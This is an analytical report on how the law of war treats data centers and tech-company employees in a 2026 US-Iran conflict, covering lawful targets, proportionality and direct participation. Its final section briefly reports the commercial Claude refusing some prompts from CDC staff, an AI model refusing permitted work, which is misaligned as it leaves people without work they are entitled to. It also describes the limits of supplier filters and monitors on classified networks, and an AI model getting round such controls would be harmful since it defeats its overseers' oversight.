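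Some of this work can be done far from the people who use it. A signal in a fiber cable takes a little over a tenth of a second to travel from the Gulf to Virginia and back, and perhaps twice that on a real network. That delay hardly matters when a language model needs several seconds to write an answer, though it matters more for live video from dozens of drones or for a ship with a poor connection. The Pentagon could therefore keep much of its work in the United States, as its rules on storing defense data already require by default, and send containers only where the link is too slow.

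Moving military systems out of the commercial cloud may also weaken the supplier's control over how they are used. OpenAI enforces limits on its model with filters that it runs in the cloud. If the Pentagon ran the model in a container on a remote base, OpenAI would find it harder to update those filters or notice a breach. Company limits and separate systems are both meant to protect civilians, but the limits depend on the supplier staying closely involved. UNIDIR also warns that militaries may bring civilian engineers to the battlefield to keep such equipment running. In that case, separation would protect the cloud's civilian customers but endanger the supplier's staff.

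Some of these costs would fall if companies separated only the work that matters to the fighting. Intelligence analysis, targeting and command systems could go to separate sites, while routine office work stayed in the ordinary cloud, since an enemy would gain little by bombing a server that handles a navy's travel forms. The line would not always be clear, because some systems do both kinds of work. Maven, for example, now handles logistics and budgets as well as targets. A company could move such mixed systems to the separate sites and leave most of the rest where it is.

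### Whether separation would have protected the Gulf's customers

No public evidence shows that any military used the Amazon sites that Iran hit, and UNIDIR still knew of no such evidence in April. If the sites held only civilian work, they already had the separation the ICRC recommends, and Iran attacked them anyway. If they held military work, moving it elsewhere might have removed the reason for the strikes, or might only have made the strikes harder to justify.

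Iran's threats suggest that the choice of building may not have mattered much. In March the Tasnim news agency published a list of around 30 sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle and called them "enemy technology infrastructure", according to SMEX. If Iran was choosing targets by company, Amazon's civilian data centers would be in danger wherever it kept its military work. Customers would be safer only with a provider that sold nothing to any army, and the largest cloud companies all sell to the Pentagon.

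Separation still has value against an enemy that tries to follow the law, because it makes clear which building is military and would make an attack on the civilian one harder to excuse. But the enemy has to believe that the civilian building is what the company says it is, and the company's word may not be enough, since these companies keep their client lists private. An outside inspector, perhaps from a neutral country, could check a cloud region and report only that it did no military work. The military would have to accept inspections near its suppliers, and the company would have to turn away any military customer that later wanted to use the region.

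## When a data center becomes a lawful target

Like any other building, a data center is a lawful target only if it is a military objective. It must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a definite military advantage. Both conditions must be met "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a data center's status can change from month to month.

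### The two parts of the test

An object can contribute to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank contributes by nature, because it is a weapon even when parked. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, explains in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that warehouses and power plants have no inherent military character. Neither does an ordinary commercial data center. A data center's location might count if it stood inside a secure military area, according to Moffet and Travers in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. Usually, though, the question is what armed forces do with the building now (its use) or are going to do with it (its purpose).

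The threshold for an effective contribution is fairly low. In Just Security's March analysis of the Amazon strikes, Schmitt and Klaudia Klonowska list storing and processing military intelligence, supporting operational planning and running military AI as uses that clearly meet it. A data center would not meet it if it held only the personnel files of civilian employees with no part in the war, such as park rangers who work for the US Army Corps of Engineers.

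Claims about future use are easier to abuse, because almost any data center could do military work one day. Schmitt writes that the attacker needs evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the building for military work. Suitable chips in an empty hall are not enough, but an intercepted order to install a targeting system there next week probably would be.

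The second part of the test is stricter. The advantage from an attack must be definite, which the Pentagon's law of war manual defines as concrete and perceptible rather than hypothetical. It must also be military, so frightening investors or pushing a government toward negotiations does not count. If an army moves its work out of a data center and has no plan to return, the building becomes civilian again, so an attacker relying on three-month-old intelligence may hit a protected site.

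### Why a defense contract is not enough

The Pentagon's cloud contract with Amazon shows that the American military uses some of Amazon's computers, but not which ones. Amazon has more than 900 data centers in over 50 countries, according to Moffet and Travers. An attacker has to judge each building separately. Schmitt illustrates this with Ukraine's strikes in July 2026 on two warehouses of Wildberries, a Russian online retailer. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the warehouses supplied parts for drones. If he was right, those two were military objectives, but that did not make the company's other warehouses lawful targets. Likewise, Iran's published lists of sites belonging to American technology companies do not show what happens at any of them.

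Some cloud data centers pass the test. Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Defense Department, with data centers in Des Moines, Iowa, and in northern Virginia, according to The Intercept. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international law scholar, told the outlet that an enemy may target a center that supports the Pentagon's main cloud contract. Since the United States is at war with Iran, that would make the Des Moines data center a lawful target, subject to the rule of proportionality, however hard it would be for Iran to reach. Because its status depends on the work done there, Microsoft's other data centers in Iowa would remain civilian unless the military used them too.

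Whether training an AI model makes a data center a lawful target may depend on when the training happens. Anthropic built Claude partly with 500,000 chips in an $11 billion Amazon data center in Indiana, and newspapers have reported that the military used Claude against Iran. Kalpouzos thinks that past training doesn't make the Indiana site a target, but that it could become one if Anthropic were using it to adjust the model the military is now using, for example by improving how the model classifies objects. Just Security agrees that training a model before its use in a conflict is not enough to make a data center a target.

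The Pentagon's manual extends the test to objects that support an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, such as oil exports that pay for a war. Schmitt reports that most states and commentators reject this broader interpretation because almost any productive business could qualify. Just Security's *Targeting Enemy Logistics* argues that American practice still requires a causal link between the object and military action. The dispute matters to technology companies because an enemy that adopted the broad interpretation could argue that the Gulf's AI industry sustains the American war effort, since the Gulf states have pledged more than $2 trillion in AI-related investments with the United States.

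### Iran's reasons for striking Amazon

Iranian state television first said that the Revolutionary Guard had attacked the data centers "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. If "identify" means "find out", Iran admitted breaking the law, because an attacker has to establish what a building does before firing at it. The Intercept took the statement to mean that Iran wanted to highlight the centers' role, which would imply that Iran thought it already knew what that role was. The English version alone doesn't show which meaning Iran intended.

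Iran has also given a more specific reason, arguing that the US military used the sites to host systems for intelligence analysis and war simulations, according to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026). Intelligence analysis for the war would meet the first part of the test, and losing it would probably meet the second. But Moffet and Travers found no public information to support Iran's claims.

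After its missiles hit Bahrain on July 21, Iran said it had struck Amazon again because the company provides cloud services for American military intelligence, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a republished CNN article. That is a grievance against Amazon, but it doesn't show whether the building in Bahrain was used for that work.

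The same article describes Iran's strategy as answering military might with economic pain. A wish to hurt the economy would not make an attack unlawful if the data center actually did military work and losing it would set back the enemy's forces. If those conditions are not met, economic damage cannot substitute for a military advantage. In October, *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, carried a warning that further American aggression could put data centers across the region at risk. That threat is hard to fit into the test because it depends on what Washington does next, not on what a particular data center does.

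### Where American military data normally stays

An American rule that normally keeps military cloud data in the United States or on Defense Department premises also counts against Iran's claim. The Amazon sites in the Emirates and Bahrain were not on American bases. An official could have approved an exception, but Klonowska and Schmitt did not know of one and thought officials would hesitate to grant one for classified data.

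The rule makes it unlikely that American military data was stored in the Gulf, but other military uses could still have made the sites targets. The rule covers where data is stored, and may not apply to an AI model that processes data only briefly. It also does not bind the Emirati, Bahraini or Israeli armed forces. All three states were in an armed conflict with Iran by the time of the strikes, so military work for any of them could have made a data center a target.

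### What an attacker must do when in doubt

Under the prevailing view of the law, an attacker who is unsure whether a building is military must treat it as civilian. The Pentagon's manual tells commanders to presume that objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify a target beforehand.

No commander is completely certain, so the law has to tolerate some doubt. Klonowska and Schmitt say the acceptable amount depends on factors such as the value of the target, the chance that the attack will achieve its aim and the harm to civilians if the information is wrong. An attacker should want much better evidence before striking a large cloud data center than before striking an isolated shed, because a mistake about the data center can cut off banks and payment companies in several countries, as happened in March.

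The secrecy and mobility of cloud work make that evidence hard to get. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that the services a data center supports may not be clear even from inside it.

If doubt always protects a commercial data center, an army can shield its targeting software by renting space among civilian customers. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) also rejects the opposite rule, under which a whole commercial cloud becomes military once it does any military work. But attackers can reduce doubt with spies, hackers and intercepted communications, and a state that has learned from them that a particular site runs an enemy's targeting system may act on that knowledge. The presumption of civilian status mainly prevents attacks based on a company's reputation.

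### Two views of the Gulf strikes

Klonowska and Schmitt reach no firm verdict on the Amazon strikes. If the sites did no military work and were not almost certain to do any, Iran attacked civilian objects and broke the law. If they did military work, the strikes could still have been unlawful because of the harm to civilians, but judging that would require knowing what Iran knew and what it expected to gain. The drone that damaged the Bahrain data center on March 2 may have been aimed at something else nearby, in which case the data center's losses would count as incidental damage from an attack on that target.

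Moffet and Travers, two researchers at Queen's University Belfast, think the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes, since nothing indicated that any military was using the Gulf sites for AI or was going to. Desmarais's *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* reports that Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also thought the target was very likely purely civilian.

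The two camps mostly agree on the facts but differ in how they treat missing information. Because Iran had a duty to verify its targets, Moffet and Travers treat the lack of any public sign of military use as strong evidence that there was none. Klonowska and Schmitt allow that Iran may have had secret intelligence. Their caution is right for a formal finding of guilt, but it should not help Iran much in public argument. Iran has had months to show that a particular building did military work, and its July statement still relied on Amazon's role as a contractor.

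Moffet and Travers also argue that the strikes may have been unlawful even if American or Israeli forces were using the sites. A missile cannot hit only particular servers, so they say that striking a data center with both military and civilian users risks being an indiscriminate attack, one that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military target. They cite the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. It treats an attack on a mostly civilian data center as indiscriminate when the attacker could have used a more precise cyber weapon against only the military servers.

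That argument is weaker than the first. The Tallinn example depends on the attacker having a more precise option, which Iran may not have had. Under the dominant legal view, military use turns the whole building into a single military objective, so a missile aimed at the building is aimed at a specific military target. Whether the civilian losses were too high is then a question of proportionality, and states disagree about which losses to count.

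### One building under both views

Suppose a data center has 1,000 racks of servers (all numbers here are invented). An army at war has a contract for 100 of them and keeps a backup at a second site. A hospital group, two banks and hundreds of small companies use the other 900, which hold equipment worth $180 million.

The army's contract for a tenth of the racks does not alone make the building a target. Suppose the army leaves 30 of its 100 racks empty, uses 60 for old training videos, and runs software on the last ten that picks out targets in drone footage. Those ten racks, one percent of the building, are enough for an effective contribution to military action. The amount of civilian work in the building does not matter at this stage. Schmitt gives the example of a power plant that contributes to military action by supplying a command post, even if nearly all its electricity goes to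 civilians.

The attacker must also assess the military advantage of destroying the building. If a missile destroys it, the army can restart the software at its second site in four hours. Klonowska and Schmitt think that a backup does not stop the building from being a military objective, and UNIDIR likewise thinks that assessment must leave backups out. But Klonowska and Schmitt add that a backup reduces the advantage the attacker weighs against civilian harm. Losing the software for four hours might matter a great deal on the morning of an offensive but hardly at all in a quiet week.

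The attacker must then decide what civilian harm to weigh against the expected military advantage. The United States and Israel hold that a building that cannot be attacked in parts is one military objective, including its civilian contents. The ICRC holds that harm to the building's civilian parts still counts.

| Expected loss | US and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| The 900 civilian racks | Does not count | Counts, if the attacker can tell which they are |
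| Two guards on the night shift | Counts | Counts |
| Damage to the clinic next door | Counts | Counts |
| Patients who die because the hospital loses its systems | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| Bank customers who cannot log in for a week | Does not count | Does not count unless it leads to physical harm |

Under the first view, the $180 million of civilian equipment does not count as harm to be weighed against the military gain. A commander who expects a big gain from four hours of disruption could decide that the possible deaths of two guards and damage to the clinic are not excessive. Under the second view, the commander must also count the 900 racks of other people's equipment, and an attack that causes a four-hour delay starts to look unlawful. If the army had no backup and needed a month to recover, the attack would be easier to justify under either view. The law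 provides no formula for comparing lives, equipment and hours, so two honest commanders could disagree.

The views also differ on precautions, the duty to look for a less harmful way to achieve the same result. Under the ICRC's view, the attacker must consider ways to spare the civilian racks, such as having hackers cut the army off from its software or using a small weapon to destroy only the hall with the army's racks. Under the American view, the attacker must consider such options only to protect the guards, the clinic and others outside the military objective. Schmitt holds a minority position between the two. He thinks that if the attacker can identify the military part and hit only that, the rest of the building stays civilian.

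If the army's racks in the example stood in a separate building, only that building would be a target, and damage to its neighbor would count under every view. But Hickey and colleagues note that cloud companies often separate military from civilian data only through software, on shared machines. If the army's program can run on any of the 1,000 racks, an attacker may be unable to identify any rack as purely civilian, and the ICRC's view protects the other customers much less.

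### Lost data and lost service

The table leaves out the records on the civilian servers, because states and lawyers disagree about whether data is an "object". Proportionality covers death, injury and damage to civilian objects. If a hospital's patient files are objects, destroying the only copy is damage, and an attacker has to weigh it. If they are not, the attacker weighs only the damage to the servers and any harm to patients from losing the files. The ICRC has argued that files should not lose protection just because they are digital. Under the American view of mixed buildings, an attacker does not have to weigh the civilian servers inside the target, and probably would not have to weigh the files on them either.

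UNIDIR asks whether treating data as an object could make military data in a shared data center a lawful target in its own right. If so, an attacker might justify damaging the building to destroy the data, even if the machines there did little else for the army.

Lost service counts even less. Lawyers generally agree that inconvenience is not harm in the legal sense. Klonowska and Schmitt say an attacker could ignore people in Dubai who could not reach their bank accounts, unless this eventually led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. A hospital outage that endangered patients would count. Lawyers have not settled whether it is harm when a system stops working but nothing is broken and nobody is hurt. Most of what Amazon's Gulf customers experienced in the first weeks is therefore either excluded from the calculation or disputed.

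Losing water or power comes closer to the kind of harm the law recognizes. Moffet and Travers argue that if software in a data center controls desalination, an attack on the data center could violate the separate ban on destroying objects that civilians need to survive. That is a reasonable reading of a rule written with food stores and waterworks in mind, but the desalination plant would have to depend on the data center. A plant that staff can run by hand for a week would not stop as soon as it lost its cloud service.

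Attackers also need to weigh only the harm they can foresee. Cloud companies hide their customers' identities for good security reasons, so an attacker can claim it did not know a hospital relied on the building. Hickey and colleagues, who work at the law firm Mayer Brown, advise companies to tell possible attackers that a site is civilian and what harm an attack would cause. A company could announce that a cloud region serves hospitals without naming the hospitals. An attacker who had read the announcement could no longer claim ignorance, but the announcement would also help an attacker who wanted to cause economic damage choose a target.

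### The strikes on Tehran

American and Israeli forces also hit data centers. Moffet and Travers report that they bombed at least two in Tehran on March 5, and describe this as a response to Iran's strikes on Amazon. SMEX cites civil society reports that one of the Tehran data centers had links to the Revolutionary Guard. The Guard is part of Iran's armed forces, so a data center that stored its intelligence or ran its operations would easily pass the test for a lawful target. "Links" could also mean a business interest, which would not be enough. Moffet and Travers found too little information to say whether these strikes were lawful.

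More is known about a third strike. Iran International reported in *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) that a missile destroyed a digital security center of Bank Sepah, a state-owned bank, on March 11 while it was processing military salaries. The Jerusalem Post reported that the bank is largely responsible for paying the military and the Revolutionary Guard, and that the strike would probably delay their pay. The United States had earlier sanctioned the bank for financing Iran's defense ministry, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). NDTV described the missile as apparently American or Israeli.

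Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the attackers had bombed a branch of the country's oldest bank "while full of employees", and Iranian media reported an unspecified number of deaths, according to Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets*.

It is debatable whether a payroll computer contributes to military action. *Targeting Enemy Logistics* offers some support for the attackers. It discusses Israel's claim that Hezbollah used money at a Lebanese financial institution to buy weapons and pay fighters, and compares such funds to a military treasury. But soldiers can keep fighting when their pay is late, and The Jerusalem Post expected the bank to look for other ways to pay them. The military advantage would have been more definite if the strike had stopped payments for weapons or fuel.

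The strike also raises a question about precautions, because an apparent cyberattack had disrupted Bank Sepah's services the day before the missile hit. If the same side was behind both, it had a way to interrupt the payroll without killing bank employees, and it would have to explain why that was not enough.

None of the parties can justify such attacks simply by pointing to what the other side did first. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy stop its own violations. The law allows one only if it responds to a continuing violation, comes after other measures have failed, is proportionate, has high-level approval and is announced as a reprisal. According to Just Security's guide to targeting in the wars with Iran, it would be difficult to conclude that the parties have met these conditions. Schmitt adds that a reprisal may be directed only at the state that committed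 the violation. Iran therefore could not answer an unlawful American strike on Tehran by bombing a civilian data center in Bahrain.

Russia used the same kind of argument to defend a September 2026 strike on Ukrainian data centers, saying that Ukrainian military intelligence used the site, according to *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (Morales, 2026). The attack cut off 100,000 households. In October, Ukraine struck data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (CEOBS, 2026) conservatively counts 27 attacks by October 17. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, OBrien (2026) expects states to regard data centers as legitimate strategic targets from now on. The attacks show that militaries are willing to strike data centers, and they could eventually change the law if enough states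 came to defend them as lawful. So far, Russia and Iran have both justified their strikes by claiming military use, which suggests that they still accept the existing legal test or want others to think so.

### Data centers in neutral countries

A data center can support the military of a country thousands of miles away. An Israeli intelligence unit reportedly stored Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. If a state at war with Israel had learned of this while the calls were still there, it could have argued that the Dutch data center met both parts of the test for a lawful target.

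It still could not have lawfully bombed the building on that basis alone. The Netherlands was not a party to the war, and the law of neutrality protects the territory of states outside a conflict. An exception applies when a neutral state is unable or unwilling to stop one side from using its territory for military operations. The United States accepts this exception, but its limits are disputed, and it is far from clear that renting server space counts as such use. The attacker would first have to ask the Dutch government to act. A missile fired without that step would be an attack on the Netherlands and could bring its NATO allies into the war.

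Neutrality protected Amazon's customers in the Gulf much less, because Iran was already in an armed conflict with the Emirates and Bahrain when it struck the data centers. The buildings it could lawfully attack there therefore depended on the ordinary rules on military objectives.

UNIDIR worries that clouds will make such cases more common. A state that wants to cut off its enemy's computing may find that the servers are spread across several neutral countries, and striking them would widen the war. Cloud companies affect this risk when they decide where a military customer's work may run. If a provider kept that work inside the customer's borders, an enemy would have no reason to strike other countries to stop it, but the customer would lose the backups abroad that help it survive an attack.

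## When company staff lose their protection from attack

On March 31, 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a list of eighteen companies it would treat as targets and told their employees to leave their workplaces immediately. It also told everyone living within a kilometer to evacuate, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. It said it would destroy company facilities in return for each assassination in Iran, starting at 8 p.m. Tehran time the next day.

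The Guard accused American technology companies of being the main element in planning and tracking those killings, whose victims included Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. According to Quartz, the Guard was threatening the companies' sites in the Middle East rather than in the United States.

The accusation fits some of the companies on the Guard's list. Palantir builds Maven, and Microsoft, Google and Oracle sell the Pentagon cloud services. But the Guard also listed Apple, Tesla, JPMorgan and two Gulf firms, G42 and Spire Solutions. It left out Amazon, whose data centers Iran had already bombed, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. The law does not allow attacks on people because of their employer, and even if it did, the list would be a poor guide to who was taking part in the war.

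### The test for taking part

As civilians, company employees keep their protection from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", but no treaty defines that phrase. The ICRC held expert meetings on it from 2003 to 2008, but the experts could not agree on several points, so the ICRC published its own interpretation, *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009). Under this guidance, an act must meet all three of its criteria to count as direct participation. The guidance is not binding, but several states support the test.

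The "threshold of harm" requires an act likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, to kill or injure protected people, or to destroy protected objects. "Direct causation" requires a direct link between the act and that harm, or between the harm and a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part. "Belligerent nexus" means that the act is specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another. The threshold of harm is fairly easy to meet because disrupting a military network is enough, so most arguments about technology workers concern causation.

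A civilian who meets the test loses protection only during the act, including preparation for it and travel to and from its location. Someone who launches a cyberattack from an ordinary desk doesn't need to travel, so they lose protection for little more than the time spent on the work itself. Critics call this a "revolving door" because a person can fight every day and regain protection every night. The Pentagon's law of war manual rejects this recurring protection for people who take part repeatedly. The ICRC replies that a civilian who has stopped fighting poses no military threat at that moment. When in doubt, an attacker must presume that the person is protected.

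While a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, the enemy may attack that person directly and need not count their death as civilian harm. Taking part does not itself violate the law of armed conflict, but a civilian lacks a soldier's immunity for lawful acts of war, so Iran could try a captured engineer under its own criminal law.

### A researcher, a technician and a cyber defender

Under this test, whether staff lose protection depends on their work. An AI researcher in California might train a general language model that her company sells to banks, schools and the military. The United States is a party to the war, so the law of armed conflict would govern an Iranian attack on her. But Melzer treats scientific research and weapons design as building up a country's capacity to fight, which is not direct participation unless it forms an integral part of a specific operation. She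 is also not designing the model to harm Iran. Her position would change if she spent a week adapting it to recognize Iranian launchers for a strike planned for that Friday.

A technician who replaces failed drives in a data center also remains a civilian, even if the center runs targeting software and is itself a lawful target. The ICRC's experts reached the same conclusion about workers in munitions factories. An enemy may bomb the factory, subject to proportionality, but may not shoot the workers on their way home, and it must count them when it weighs the expected civilian harm. Replacing drives is further from the fighting than making shells. The technician is in more physical danger than the researcher, though, because he works inside the building. Amazon did not say whether the March strikes on its data centers had injured any employees, according to The Record.

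The hardest of the three cases is a security specialist who blocks an Iranian intrusion as it happens. If the intruders are trying to shut down a hospital, she keeps her protection. *The Business of Battle* (Horowitz, 2024) explains that the ICRC does not regard stopping an unlawful attack on civilian systems as an act designed to help one side in the war. That exception does not apply if they are trying to disable a military targeting system, which is a lawful target. Blocking them then directly defeats an enemy operation, and she probably meets all three criteria if she knows whose system she is defending. Her loss of protection can therefore be clearer than that of someone who helped build the weapon, even though her whole job is defense.

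An employee defending a shared cloud may not know which customer the intruders are after. If she is totally unaware of her role in the fighting, she keeps her protection from attack, but the enemy cannot easily tell what she knows. If she sets a program to block intrusions and goes home, the better view is that her participation in the fighting ends when she stops working, since killing her would not stop the program.

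Companies also share information about hackers with governments. Horowitz doubts that this would usually cause harm directly enough for staff to lose their protection, but he allows that it could in exceptional cases. An analyst who writes a general report on a hacking group's methods is less likely to lose protection than one who supplies live details that a military unit uses to strike back.

### The engineer who tunes a targeting system

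Palantir employs "forward deployed engineers", civilians who work alongside customers and configure its software for them. During a bombing campaign, one of them might work at a headquarters in the Gulf, adjusting targeting software that keeps misidentifying trucks as missile launchers. Analysts would then check the software's list of possible targets, an officer would approve one and a pilot would fire. Palantir says that its Maven software makes no lethal decisions and that people choose the targets.

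The ICRC holds that an act causes harm directly only if it does so in "one causal step". The engineer's adjustment is several steps away from the explosion. But when many people carry out an attack together, each contribution counts as direct if it is an integral part of a concrete and coordinated tactical operation. Melzer gives identifying targets and passing tactical intelligence to attacking forces as examples. The engineer therefore loses her protection if she runs the software to produce coordinates for a specific raid, but not if she fixes a general fault for a later version.

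Much of the engineer's work would fall between those cases. In another of Melzer's examples, loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack is direct participation even if the crew will choose the target in flight, while shipping bombs to a depot for unspecified later use is not. So the engineer's work can count as direct participation even if she doesn't know exactly what the pilots will hit, but only if it is preparation for a particular operation.

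In Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026), the legal scholar Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon defines the operation more broadly. She argues that it can be the whole American targeting campaign against Iran, so an engineer who helps operate Maven in it may be taking part without knowing which strikes will follow. She would still protect most Palantir employees, including engineers who work on its general AI infrastructure. Her approach suits software that runs continuously, but it stretches the word "tactical". If a campaign that struck thousands of targets is one operation, it is harder to explain why the people who schedule its fuel deliveries are not part of it too.

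Michael Schmitt, who took part in the ICRC's meetings, rejects the "one causal step" rule. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), he restates a test he proposed in 2004, based on how critical a person's act is to the use of violence against the enemy. Under this test, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities by performing an indispensable function in making the use of force possible.

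The disagreement grew out of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, where improvised bombs caused more coalition casualties than any other weapon. The ICRC held that planting or detonating such a bomb counted as taking part directly in hostilities, but that assembling one was too remote from the harm. Experts with military experience strongly disagreed, because insurgents often built the bombs close to where they would soon use them. Schmitt thinks closeness in time and place helps to show whether someone is taking part. The engineer resembles the bomb maker more than the munitions worker by that measure, since software she corrects in the morning may help to select targets that night.

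Applied to three of her possible tasks, the two tests come out roughly as follows:

| Task | ICRC guidance | Schmitt's test |
|---|---|---|
| Installing the software in peacetime, with no operation planned | Protected | Probably protected |
| Improving how it recognizes launchers throughout a campaign | Probably protected, unless the work is part of a particular operation | Probably not protected, if the system is critical to the strikes |
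| Producing coordinates for tonight's raid | Not protected during the work | Not protected |

Schmitt argues that soldiers will lose respect for a law that shields people who are deeply involved in attacks on them. He also thinks a broad definition protects civilians as a whole by encouraging them to stay away from the fighting. That incentive works only if employees know how an enemy will classify their work, but his test depends on many facts about the weapon and their role that they may never learn.

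Melzer objects that indispensability is easy to abuse because the attacker decides who is indispensable. The Guard's statement, for example, called technology companies the main element in the killings without showing what any employee had done. That claim would not meet Schmitt's test either, because he judges each person's work separately.

Schmitt wrote the essay after Israel killed several Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. He leaned toward thinking the killings were lawful but said he did not have enough facts. Another post on Völkerrechtsblog reports that most academic experts reject the view that such scientists participate directly in hostilities. It adds that the United States describes civilians in key weapons-program posts as "quasi-combatants". The United States would find it awkward to defend that position and then object if Iran applied it to the engineers who run Maven.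 The ICRC's narrower rule protects American engineers better, but it also protects Iran's scientists.

The California researcher would probably keep protection from attack under Schmitt's test too. Schmitt says that scientists lose protection only if they are working to produce or employ a weapon, and that research which merely turns out to be useful for one is not enough.

### Executives in uniform and contractors in the field

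Some technology executives have a different status because they have joined the military. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four of them as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, to serve as part-time technology advisers in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil, then of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief.

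The test for civilians does not apply to serving officers. An enemy may attack members of the armed forces at any time, whatever their duties, unless they are wounded, captured or otherwise out of the fight. An officer who only advises on software is as lawful a target as one who commands a battalion. In return, officers have immunity for lawful acts of war and become prisoners of war if captured.

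Under the ICRC's guidance, reservists become civilians again when they leave active duty and return to civilian life. Sankar would therefore be a combatant while on duty and a civilian when he went back to running Palantir's technology. An enemy would have difficulty knowing which he was at a given time, particularly if he did his Army work remotely. An officer on duty in a company office would also put colleagues at risk, because an attack on the officer could be lawful even if it injured them, provided the expected harm was not excessive.

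The engineer at the Gulf headquarters has probably not joined the Army. The Third Geneva Convention recognizes people who accompany armed forces without belonging to them, such as supply contractors. The military must authorize them and give them identity cards, and if the enemy captures them they become prisoners of war. They remain civilians, so the enemy may not attack them directly unless they take part in the fighting. But a military headquarters is a lawful target, and contractors who work in one are much more likely to die in an attack on it. If the engineer helped select targets, she would probably still be a prisoner of war if captured, but her identity card would give her no immunity, and Iran could prosecute her for it.

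### What companies owe their staff

No treaty requires a company to tell its staff when their work could make them targets. Horowitz, a lawyer at the ICRC, recommends that companies and the governments they support determine together when this is the case, so that the company can inform its employees. Lawfare likewise advises companies to limit the risk that an enemy will regard staff as lawful targets. If employees are not taking part in the fighting, the company or the government can say so publicly. Even if neither does, an enemy must still check whether the employees are taking part.

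Employment law does little to protect or warn these employees. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized serious hazards, but it does not cover Americans working in Dubai. The Defense Base Act requires many military contractors to insure their overseas employees against injury and death. This insurance helps families after a loss but gives employees no advance warning of the risk.

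Secrecy makes it harder to warn staff, but a useful warning need not reveal any target. A company could tell engineers whether their task supports operations in a current war, when that support would count as taking part in the war, and what could happen if they traveled within Iran's reach. It could also let them decline the assignment, as some employees who object to military work have asked. It could have the few people who do operational work sit in separate offices, away from other staff.

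The measures companies reported in 2026 mostly dealt with the immediate danger. When the US-Iran war began, Nvidia and Amazon temporarily closed their Dubai offices (Kolodny, Elias and Palmer, *Nvidia, Amazon temporarily close Dubai offices, Google employees stranded amid US-Iran war*). Google had to get about 1,000 people out of the city while airspace closures disrupted flights (To Vima). After Iran threatened American and Israeli economic interests in the Gulf that month, Citi, Standard Chartered, HSBC, Deloitte and PwC asked staff to leave their offices (L'Orient Today, *Major financial firms evacuate offices after Iran threatens U.S. banks in Gulf*, 2026).

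Intel was the first of the eighteen companies to respond publicly to the March 31 list. It said it was taking steps to protect its workers and facilities in the Middle East, according to The Free Press Journal's *Intel Responds To Iran Threat To US Tech Firms*. Dell stopped business travel to the region until mid-April and advised staff there to work from home, according to 1001rss' *Debris from an intercepted missile struck Oracle's Dubai office*.

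On April 2 the Guard said it had struck an Oracle data center in Dubai, but the city's government denied it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*. Two days later, debris from an intercepted missile hit the front of Oracle's office building there but hurt nobody, according to Lokmat Times' *Iran Attack* (2026). Working from home protects office staff from that kind of accident, but technicians must be on site to replace drives.

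Construction workers may be the next people at risk. In late November, Iran's top security official told CNN that Tehran would target AI facilities under construction in the Middle East if the war resumed, according to i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026). Even if an unfinished data center were a lawful target, the workers building it would be civilians.

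## Whether a company can hold a government to its terms

A supplier that wants to keep its model out of certain operations can write limits into the contract, build them into the product, or stop supplying it. All three methods are weaker when a military runs the product on a classified network. A government can also push back, as the US government did against Anthropic in 2026.

### Contracts, technical controls and withdrawal

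A supplier can enforce a contract term only after learning of a breach, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts that the Defense Department sends to Claude. Its usage policy for military work bound platform partners, such as Palantir, that pass Claude on to the department, so a complaint about what a military unit had done would probably start as a complaint to a business partner. If Anthropic won the dispute, it might get damages or an end to the contract, but long after the use it objected to.

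A technical control works even if the supplier never learns of the request. Filters around a model can block requests, but somebody has to operate them. OpenAI says it runs its own filters for the Pentagon, whereas the monitor on Claude Gov only scores prompts. Refusals learned in training stay with the model, even on a classified network. But the Pentagon tests each new Claude model, so it would probably notice if one refused a large class of military tasks, and could then reject it.

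Civilian agencies have run into refusals too. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

Withdrawal takes effect slowly. Once the department has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and the model does not change on its own. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a replacement, which the department tests before deciding whether to install it. If a company stops supplying models, the military still has one that works as well as it did on the first day, though it gradually falls behind competing models.

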